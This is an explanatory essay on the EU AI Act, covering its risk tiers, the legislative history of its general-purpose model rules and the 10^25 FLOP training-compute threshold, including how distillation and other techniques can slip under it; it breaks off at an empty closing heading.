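# Extending the EU's AI rules to more powerful models

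## How the EU AI Act sorts risk

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act applies to any company that supplies AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, and to companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and AI built solely for scientific research. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the Act together with national authorities. The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus.

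The Act contains two sets of rules. The older set sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The newer set, which legislators added while negotiating the draft, applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and is strictest for the most capable ones. Whether the Act can work for much more powerful models depends mostly on the newer set. This section starts with the older rules because the newer ones use much of their vocabulary.

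For example, a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a recruitment tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to fill vacancies.

### Four levels of risk for AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour over time and then treats them worse in an unrelated setting. A city would be doing this if it refused families a nursery place because of their shopping habits. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's legal note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

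The next category is high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell only if they follow strict product rules on areas such as technical documentation, quality management and human oversight. The recruitment tool belongs in this category, and the Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

Below that level, the Act mostly requires transparency. Providers of customer-service chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, sound or text must mark the output so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

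The Act places almost no duties on the remaining AI systems, such as spam filters. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, though since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so the Act's strictest rules apply to a minority of products.

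### Why the intended use decides

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of its technical ability. A simple machine-learning program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a much more capable one that suggests recipes is not.

This way of thinking comes from EU product-safety law. A manufacturer of toys or lifts states what the product is for, checks it against the legal requirements for that use, attaches the CE marking (the sign that a product conforms to EU rules) and answers to market surveillance authorities if something goes wrong. The AI Act adopts much of this system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, contains definitions of conformity assessment, CE marking, recall and withdrawal that resemble those in product-safety law. It also defines a system's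 "intended purpose", on which classification depends, as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, both set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The first, under product law, applies when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Omnibus tied this route more closely to the provider's intention. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has a safety function only where its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature that only makes a machine more convenient has no such function, even inside a regulated product. The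 definition also still covers components whose failure would endanger people or property.

A system can also be high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and a tool that ranks applicants on their personal data almost certainly profiles them. Having a human recruiter make the final decision does not change this, because under the Commission's draft interpretation, as reported by Legal 500, human involvement does not by itself keep a system out of the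 high-risk class.

Classifying a system by its intended purpose works well enough for a lift, but less well for a product sold as useful for nearly anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs.

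The draft guidelines stretch the original idea of intended purpose considerably. The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but under the draft a foreseeable use can become an intended one because the provider failed to rule it out. Even in final form, the guidelines would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A careful provider could also stay outside the high-risk class by clearly excluding the sensitive uses in all its materials, however capable the underlying model is.

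The newest ban depends a little less on the provider's intent and more on what the system can do. It covers AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of an image generator can violate the ban without wanting such material to be made, if users can foreseeably and repeatably produce it without significant technical changes and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

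### The separate track for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose, since the same model can be part of a recruitment tool, a tax helper and a game. The Act therefore defines these models as ones that perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can form part of many different systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, deals directly with their providers.

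The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended, sets four baseline duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. For its training data, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers learned in training) open to all, are exempt from the first two duties.

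That exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the definition is relative, in principle it applies to new generations of models without being rewritten. In practice, under *Article 51*, as reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds a fixed amount, and the Commission can also designate a model by decision.

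Four extra duties apply to the providers of these models, in the wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* somewhat shortened:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the development, sale or use of the model.
- Report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
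- Secure the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of the four mentions a particular use. "Systemic risk" means risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from the model's developer to the final user. The impact may come from the reach of the models or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to cover dangers that nobody had in mind in 2024. The drawback is that the article does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too high. Until a European technical standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those who follow neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

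### Who owes what in the recruitment example

The developer is the model's provider. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. The developer must therefore meet the Article 53 duties and, if its model is among the most capable, the Article 55 duties. It does not have to show that the model ranks applicants fairly, because it did not sell a recruitment tool.

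The software firm is a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on a model. Because its system is meant for hiring, it is also the provider of a high-risk AI system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm carries the main burden. It must bring the tool into line with the requirements, complete the conformity assessment and write the instructions for use. It depends on the model's developer for much of the information it needs, so the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components. A breach of the article can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

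The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. Its duties are lighter than the provider's and concern how the system is used more than how it is designed. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system.

These roles can shift. If the employer resells the tool under its own brand or modifies it substantially, it takes on the duties of a provider. The same can happen if it takes a general assistant that was not high-risk and repurposes it to rank applicants. The software firm might also fine-tune the model (train it further on its own data), but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this makes a company a model provider only in exceptional cases. A company can also hold two roles at once, for example by selling a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office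 then supervises the system too, with some exceptions, whereas the independent software firm would normally answer to a national authority.

The allocation depends on being able to tell the model from the system. The recruitment tool is roughly the model plus the software around it: the recruiters' screen, the firm's written instructions to the model, the filters, and the connection to the employer's files. But the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", not "AI model" on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in much of this material. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

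Their proposal is not law, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose the tool marks down applicants from one region. The firm can fix this if the cause is in its own written instructions, but if the bias is in the trained parameters, the firm may be legally responsible for a defect that only the developer can properly repair. Sun and colleagues see a similar problem in Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, when the regulator acted against the service although the disputed personal data may already have been embedded in the model.

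The other important term is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Research, testing and development before that point are generally outside the Act. Systems have a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Its definition does not mention models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, narrows this gap somewhat by also counting a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system or puts it into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models. It is much less clear how these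 rules treat a powerful model that its developer has not yet sold to anyone, and two of the cases depend on the answer.

### What applies when

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as amended.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including systemic-risk models |
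| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the model rules, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the grace period for marking the output of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

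The Omnibus postponed the two high-risk dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not defer the bans already in force or the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law-firm briefing, points out. As a result, the rules about uses, the original core of the law, take effect last, while the model rules, a later addition, have applied since August 2025. In the example, the developer has duties today, but the software firm's high-risk duties are still more than a year away. If the firm puts its tool on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, those duties may not apply to that tool even after that date.

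### Three questions for the cases

The extra duties in Article 55 are general enough to fit a model much stronger than any that legislators knew, but they may not apply to every such model. They apply only if the model is general-purpose, counts as one of the most capable, and has been placed on the market by its developer. A dangerous model could fail any of these conditions. For example, a biology model may not be general enough, and some models caused trouble before anyone could buy them.

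The recruitment example also leaves open who should carry the strictest duties. The Act splits them between the developer, which is responsible for the model's dangers, and the software firm, which is responsible for the hiring tool. Laws that US states have written for the same models can be used to check the common claim that lawmakers agree on this point.

The Omnibus added a ban and new powers for the AI Office, but it also postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for regulated products. This only partly fits the common expectation that each revision of a first AI statute will add to it.

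## Adding general-purpose models to the draft law, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. To become law, it needed the approval of the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote. Each adopted its own position on the draft, and negotiators from the three institutions then worked out a common text in meetings called trilogues. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during this process and revised them substantially.

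The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025), a study of the Act in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, reports that its drafters had not considered them. In the recruitment example, the software firm would have carried the strict duties and the employer some lighter ones. The developer of the underlying model would have had no high-risk duties unless it sold a hiring tool itself.

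The software firm would therefore have been responsible for things it could not see. For instance, it would have had to show that the training data were suitable, although another company had chosen most of them. The Brussels think tank Bruegel called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models" in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. This research term, which most people used in the 2023 debate, means roughly the same as "general-purpose model".

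### The Council's position of 2022

National governments were working on the gap in the draft law six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They discussed a French text on general-purpose systems on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Their ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

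The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) kept the use-based method but adjusted it in new articles 4a to 4c. The requirements for high-risk systems would extend to any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. For these systems, "intended purpose" would mean possible use. The model's developer would therefore have had a version of the software firm's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment that it could carry out itself. It would also have had to give information to companies that built high-risk systems on its model.

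Two provisions weakened the duties. The duties would take effect only once the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under the supervision of member states. The Commission had 18 months from the law's entry into force to do this. A developer could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse, as the developer of a popular chatbot nearly always would.

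A deeper difficulty with "possible use" is testing. A developer can test whether a hiring tool ranks people fairly because it knows who the applicants are and what the ranking is for, but it cannot run an equivalent test for every job a general model might do. The Council left this problem to the implementing act.

Business groups disliked even this version. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". A year later, three governments made the same complaint.

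### Parliament's foundation-model article of 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Article 28b of that position gave the developer of a foundation model duties that applied before the model became part of any system on the market. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. In the recruitment example, the developer would have had these duties even if nobody built a hiring tool on its model.

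The seven obligations would have been the same for a small developer as for OpenAI. Developers of generative models would also have had to make clear when a machine had created content and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted.

Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, examine whether this was adequate for frontier models and whether it would last. They compared the draft that Parliament's committees published in May 2023 with the policies researchers were then proposing for such models. Of the seven duties, all but the one to limit energy use and waste had a counterpart in the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament had in effect moved the product rules up the supply chain to the model, in shorter and vaguer wording.

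Bas and colleagues worried most about the vagueness of Parliament's text. For example, it mentioned model evaluation with independent experts, but only as one possible way of reaching "appropriate" levels of safety and predictability, so a developer might have treated it as a recommendation. Developers did not have to notify anyone of a large training run. Bas and colleagues also found almost nothing that required developers to control access to a model or watch for misuse once it was on the market.

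They also pointed out that the definition didn't consider capability, so a modest model and the most capable one in the world fell into the same class. Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, had already suggested in July 2023 a separate category of "systemic foundation models", which regulators could identify by measures such as investment and compute. In November the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, proposed a similar class of "high-impact" models.

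Bas and colleagues acknowledged that the final Act would probably go out of date, as the Commission's first plans had, and hoped that regular updates to guidelines and annexes would help. Their paper is a desk study of one draft, so they could not observe how developers would have behaved under the rules. Their list of gaps is still useful because readers can check it against what the negotiators agreed a few months later.

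### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023, with the talks near their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would have to write model cards, or information sheets about their models (TechInformed). The codes would cover large and small providers alike, with no sanctions at first (The Decoder, *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). Under this proposal, the developer in the recruitment example would have published a model card and followed a code, while the software firm kept all its binding duties.

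The three governments had an industrial motive. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. But the governments also made an argument in their paper that deserves an answer, whatever their motive. They wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", and that the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology. The US company Microsoft had taken a similar position in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its September recommendations to the negotiators. It linked the risks of foundation models to their application and asked legislators to place responsibility "at the right level within the technology stack".

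Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Under the Act, the risk of an AI product depends on its intended use.
2. A general-purpose model has no single intended use.
3. So the Act has no way to measure the risk of a general-purpose model.

The first premise fairly describes the 2021 proposal. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) gives the reason behind it: safety rules suit single-purpose products because someone can assess the risks of that one purpose. The second premise is true almost by definition. The conclusion follows, at least for the Commission's original draft.

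Someone can accept all three steps and still conclude that the Act needs another way of measuring risk, rather than that legislators should leave models alone. To get from step 3 to the governments' position, one must also assume that harm comes from applications, so that a regulator who controls the applications controls the risk.

I think the answer depends on this unstated premise, and whether it holds depends on the harm. The premise is quite plausible for unfair hiring, because a biased model hurts applicants only when someone uses it to rank them, and the law can apply to both the firm that sells the tool and the employer that uses it.

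The premise is much weaker for misuse. Suppose a model gives a stranger real help in making a nerve agent. No company sells an application for making nerve agents, and the stranger would ignore any requirement to carry out a conformity assessment. The police may catch him eventually, but the only company a regulator can approach beforehand is the model's developer. Ojanen argues more generally that the safety risks of these models are not confined to particular uses and that nobody can reliably predict what a large model will be able to do, so there is a case for intervening during development.

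The governments had a better point when they objected to "untested norms". Parliament conceded in a recital of its own draft, which Bas and colleagues quote, that expertise in assessing foundation models was still lacking. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute and revise them often, but a weaker reason to have no binding duties.

### The two-tier deal of December 2023

Spain proposed a compromise to the other governments on 28 November. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), introduced the term "general-purpose AI model" and divided such models into two tiers. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model, inform downstream companies, respect copyright, summarise the training data and make the model's output detectable as artificial. Developers of models with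 systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, secure the model against attack and help the Commission get codes of practice written.

A model could enter the upper tier because of its capability or its reach, and Spain proposed a numerical threshold for each. The law would presume high-impact capabilities if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, and significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. A developer whose model met either threshold would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

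Spain accepted the three governments' codes but added binding duties. Following an approved code became one way to show compliance with those duties, as it still is in the final Act.

By 6 December the negotiators had a revised text, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25, a number that people still dispute. It also removed the test of 10,000 business users from the classification article and made reach part of the definition of systemic risk instead. The final Act keeps the 10,000 figure in an annex, among the criteria that the Commission considers when it designates a model. The revised text also let the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, without the committee of member states that supervises implementing acts.

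The duties moved as well. Model evaluation, which Spain had wanted from every developer, now applied only in the upper tier, together with a new duty of adversarial testing. Developers in that tier had to consider risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale and use. Set beside Parliament's seven duties, the result looks like this:

| Parliament, June 2023: every foundation model | Compromise text, 6 December 2023 |
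|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Upper tier only, for systemic risks |
| Data governance | No equivalent; all developers need a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Upper tier only: evaluation, adversarial testing and cybersecurity |
| Reduce energy use, resource use and waste | Upper tier only: record and report energy consumption |
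| Technical documentation and instructions | All developers |
| Quality management system | No equivalent |
| Registration in an EU database | Public list of upper-tier models, kept by the Commission |

Most developers therefore had fewer duties than under Parliament's text, while the few with the most capable models had firmer ones. The software firm in the example kept its high-risk duties and gained a right to information from the developer. The institutions reached political agreement within days. JD Supra's *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that all the member states approved the text in early 2024. These included the three whose governments had opposed binding rules.

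The deal closed several of the gaps that Bas and colleagues had found, but only for the upper tier. It made evaluation compulsory and required developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that they would pass it, and to report serious incidents after release. Other gaps remained because the compromise text had no specific rules on who may have access to a model and no longer mentioned the independent experts whom Parliament had wanted in evaluations.

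### One risk-based law or two regimes

The legislators thus answered the intended-use objection by judging models by their capability and reach instead of their purpose. They presented this as part of the same risk-based law. That view has some merit, because developers have more duties for models that could do more damage to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the high-risk rules also protect. A developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

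One might object that capability is not the same as risk, which usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Capability indicates something about how bad a harm could be, and reach about how many people it could affect, but neither indicates how likely it is. Two models with the same training compute fall under the same presumption even if one has well-tested safeguards and the other has none. The negotiators knew this, and in a draft recital they named other influences on risk, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone can remove its guardrails, but none of these counts towards the compute threshold.

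The objection is weaker than it seems, because intended use is also only a proxy for risk. Annex III classifies hiring tools as high-risk without anyone measuring how much harm a particular tool is likely to do. It is hard to see why a rough proxy should be acceptable for uses but not for models.

The stronger reason for speaking of two regimes is that the model rules have a separate enforcer and a separate way to show compliance. In November 2023, Spain told the other governments that the model rules needed "a new approach to the governance", with more central oversight. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls the result a "hybrid governance approach".

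So I would call the rules for general-purpose models a second regime with the same aim as the rules for high-risk uses. Extending one regime later would do little to extend the other. If the Commission adds a use to Annex III, the developer of a dangerous model has no new duties, and lowering the compute threshold does not help a rejected job applicant.

Some critics think the second regime regulates the wrong thing. Bruegel argued in 2024 that models increasingly work together with other software through apps and plugins, so nobody can assess systemic risk by looking at a single model, and that smaller models are not necessarily safer. It also cited Zenner, who had worked on the Act in Parliament and thought its mixture of product safety and fundamental rights was ill suited to AI models. These criticisms concern how legislators regulated general-purpose models and do not support leaving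 them out of the Act.

### Technology neutrality and how long the rules will last

The three governments also argued that two tiers of rules for models would break the principle of technology neutrality, which is that a law should address what a technology does and not favour or burden a particular technique. DOT Europe, a technology-industry association, and five other industry groups said much the same in November 2023. The principle has guided EU policy since the late 1990s, first in telecommunications. Its supporters expect neutral laws to last longer because they do not name techniques that may soon be obsolete.

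Spain, on the other hand, told the governments that its draft was "technology-neutral" because it addressed general-purpose models. Each side has a point, because the definition of a general-purpose model is neutral in the sense that it does not depend on the model's design, but the compute threshold singles out models made with very large training runs.

Ojanen examined whether neutrality makes the Act more future-proof. He read nine policy documents, including the final Act, the three governments' joint paper, and statements by industry and civil society, and assessed the law's scope, its capacity to anticipate risks, and its enforcement. He agrees with the critics that the model rules partly depart from neutrality, but concludes that they still made the Act more future-proof because they extended it to systems that the use-based rules could not properly cover. He thinks the Act would have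 been badly out of date without them.

That last claim is convincing, because by the time the Act entered into force in August 2024, general-purpose models were the part of AI that most people had heard of, and a law without rules for them would have needed an amendment almost at once. Ojanen also noticed that most parties invoked neutrality without defining it and used it to support what they already wanted. Industry groups stressed freedom to innovate, while civil society wanted a law that would keep protecting people.

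His wider conclusion warrants caution because he treats a rule as future-proof largely if it widens the law's scope, and almost any added rule would meet that standard. A rule can be broad when legislators write it and still become less effective later, for example if developers learn to build very capable models with less training compute. Ojanen recognizes this risk. He calls the Act's durability "merely potential" until people enforce it, and he cites DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that needed comparatively little compute, as a reason the Commission must be able to update the criteria for systemic risk.

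## The training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations

A developer trains an AI model by running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly correcting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Once the total for a general-purpose model passes 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the AI Act presumes the model is among the most capable, and its provider has the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

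The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that should change as training becomes more efficient and be supplemented with tests of capability. As of late November 2026, there was no sign that the European Commission had changed the threshold or added such tests.

### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, as reprinted by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold stands in for capability, which is harder to measure.

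A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually learn this early because they reserve chips well before a large training run. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore asks them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring the total during training and afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

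When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about weapons still has the underlying knowledge, so the training only helps the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider is told of the decision, though the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

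The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. In both cases the Commission decides whether to designate the model, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include how many businesses and individuals use the model, how autonomously it can work and what tools it can use. There is no formula for weighing these criteria. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

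The rules are less clear for a model that matches the best ones but was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It has high-impact capabilities, so it is in the class by law and its provider has the extra duties. Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the provider would also have to notify the Commission. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page likewise mentions high-impact capabilities as a trigger, alongside the compute threshold. But in its guidelines the Commission treats compute as the only trigger for notification until a delegated act adds others. On that reading, the provider of such a model could have the extra duties without having to notify the Commission.

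### Calculating the total

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

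6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold. The training run would have passed 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

The formula assumes that every parameter processes every token. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so using the full number of parameters would overstate the total. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days if they ran at half that speed.

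The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations, use 1.17 × 10^25, and still be within the accepted error. This margin matters little for the largest models, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold is treated as above it.

### What the Commission counts

Pre-training, the long initial run on broad data, is only part of the total compute. The legislators wanted to include everything that improves a model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission turned this into a general rule with a list of exceptions, which it may change as technology develops.

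| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
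| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research experiments that help only through what staff learn | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

Most of the exceptions make sense on their own. A safety test, for instance, doesn't make a model more capable, and counting its compute would give developers a reason to test less. The exception for distillation is more troublesome.

### How capability can grow faster than compute

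In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger parent. Suppose a parent model with 1 trillion parameters took 4 × 10^26 operations to train. A student with 100 billion parameters is then trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the parent generated. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the parent's tokens add 2 × 10^24. The student's total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the parent's training compute was 40 times the threshold.

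If the parent had generated all 10 trillion tokens, generating the data alone would have taken 2 × 10^25 operations, putting the student over the threshold. The gap is therefore narrower than the exception makes it seem. But if the company then published the data, those operations would no longer count on a literal reading of the guidelines.

If a company distils its own model, the Commission could argue that the student is another version of the parent, because it treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. The student would then fall under the same rules as the parent. It is unclear whether this argument would work for a student trained from scratch, and it would not apply if a different company had trained the student.

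Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and capability in a different way. The model attempts many tasks, software grades the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The Commission counts the operations that directly update the model, and probably also those used to generate the attempts, since the attempts resemble privately generated data. But an operation used for programming practice counts the same as one used for another pass over web pages, even though it may improve the model far more. Fine-tuning can also weaken the link. The law firm DLA Piper describes institutions that quickly and materially changed what openly available models could do, using fairly small data sets and little compute.

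Computation used to run a model does not count towards the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token. If its developer has it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering instead of 1,000, each answer takes a hundred times as much computation and is often better, but the model's training compute stays the same. A developer could make this change months after release, and the Commission could not detect it from the training-compute figure.

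Compute is still a useful guide to performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, tested this by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is quite good when models differ by factors of a hundred or more, but it is not precise enough near a legal threshold. For instance, Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but performed like a model that had used 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their performance may relate to training compute differently. The match is therefore likely to be worse for the newest models.

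### How many models are above the threshold

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so people outside the Commission mostly rely on estimates. Epoch lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that probably used fewer but that it cannot rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Another ten are "speculative", and for most of these Epoch gives no number and infers from the model's quality and its developer's resources that it reached the threshold.

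Epoch's list stops around the middle of 2025, so the current number is certainly higher than 33, but the list cannot show how much higher. For example, it includes neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch was testing in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Press reports in spring 2026 gave figures from 12 to more than 30 for the number of models above the threshold. The lower figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which cited an April 2026 snapshot of Epoch's data on "notable" models. Epoch includes a model in that part of its database only if it meets extra criteria, which may explain much of the difference.

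None of these figures is the number of models that currently have to comply in full. Epoch counts models wherever their developers sell them, and it includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and most of the models on Epoch's list were.

The trend in the number of models is clearer than the current total. Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover as many models as the present one did in 2025.

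### The review of the threshold

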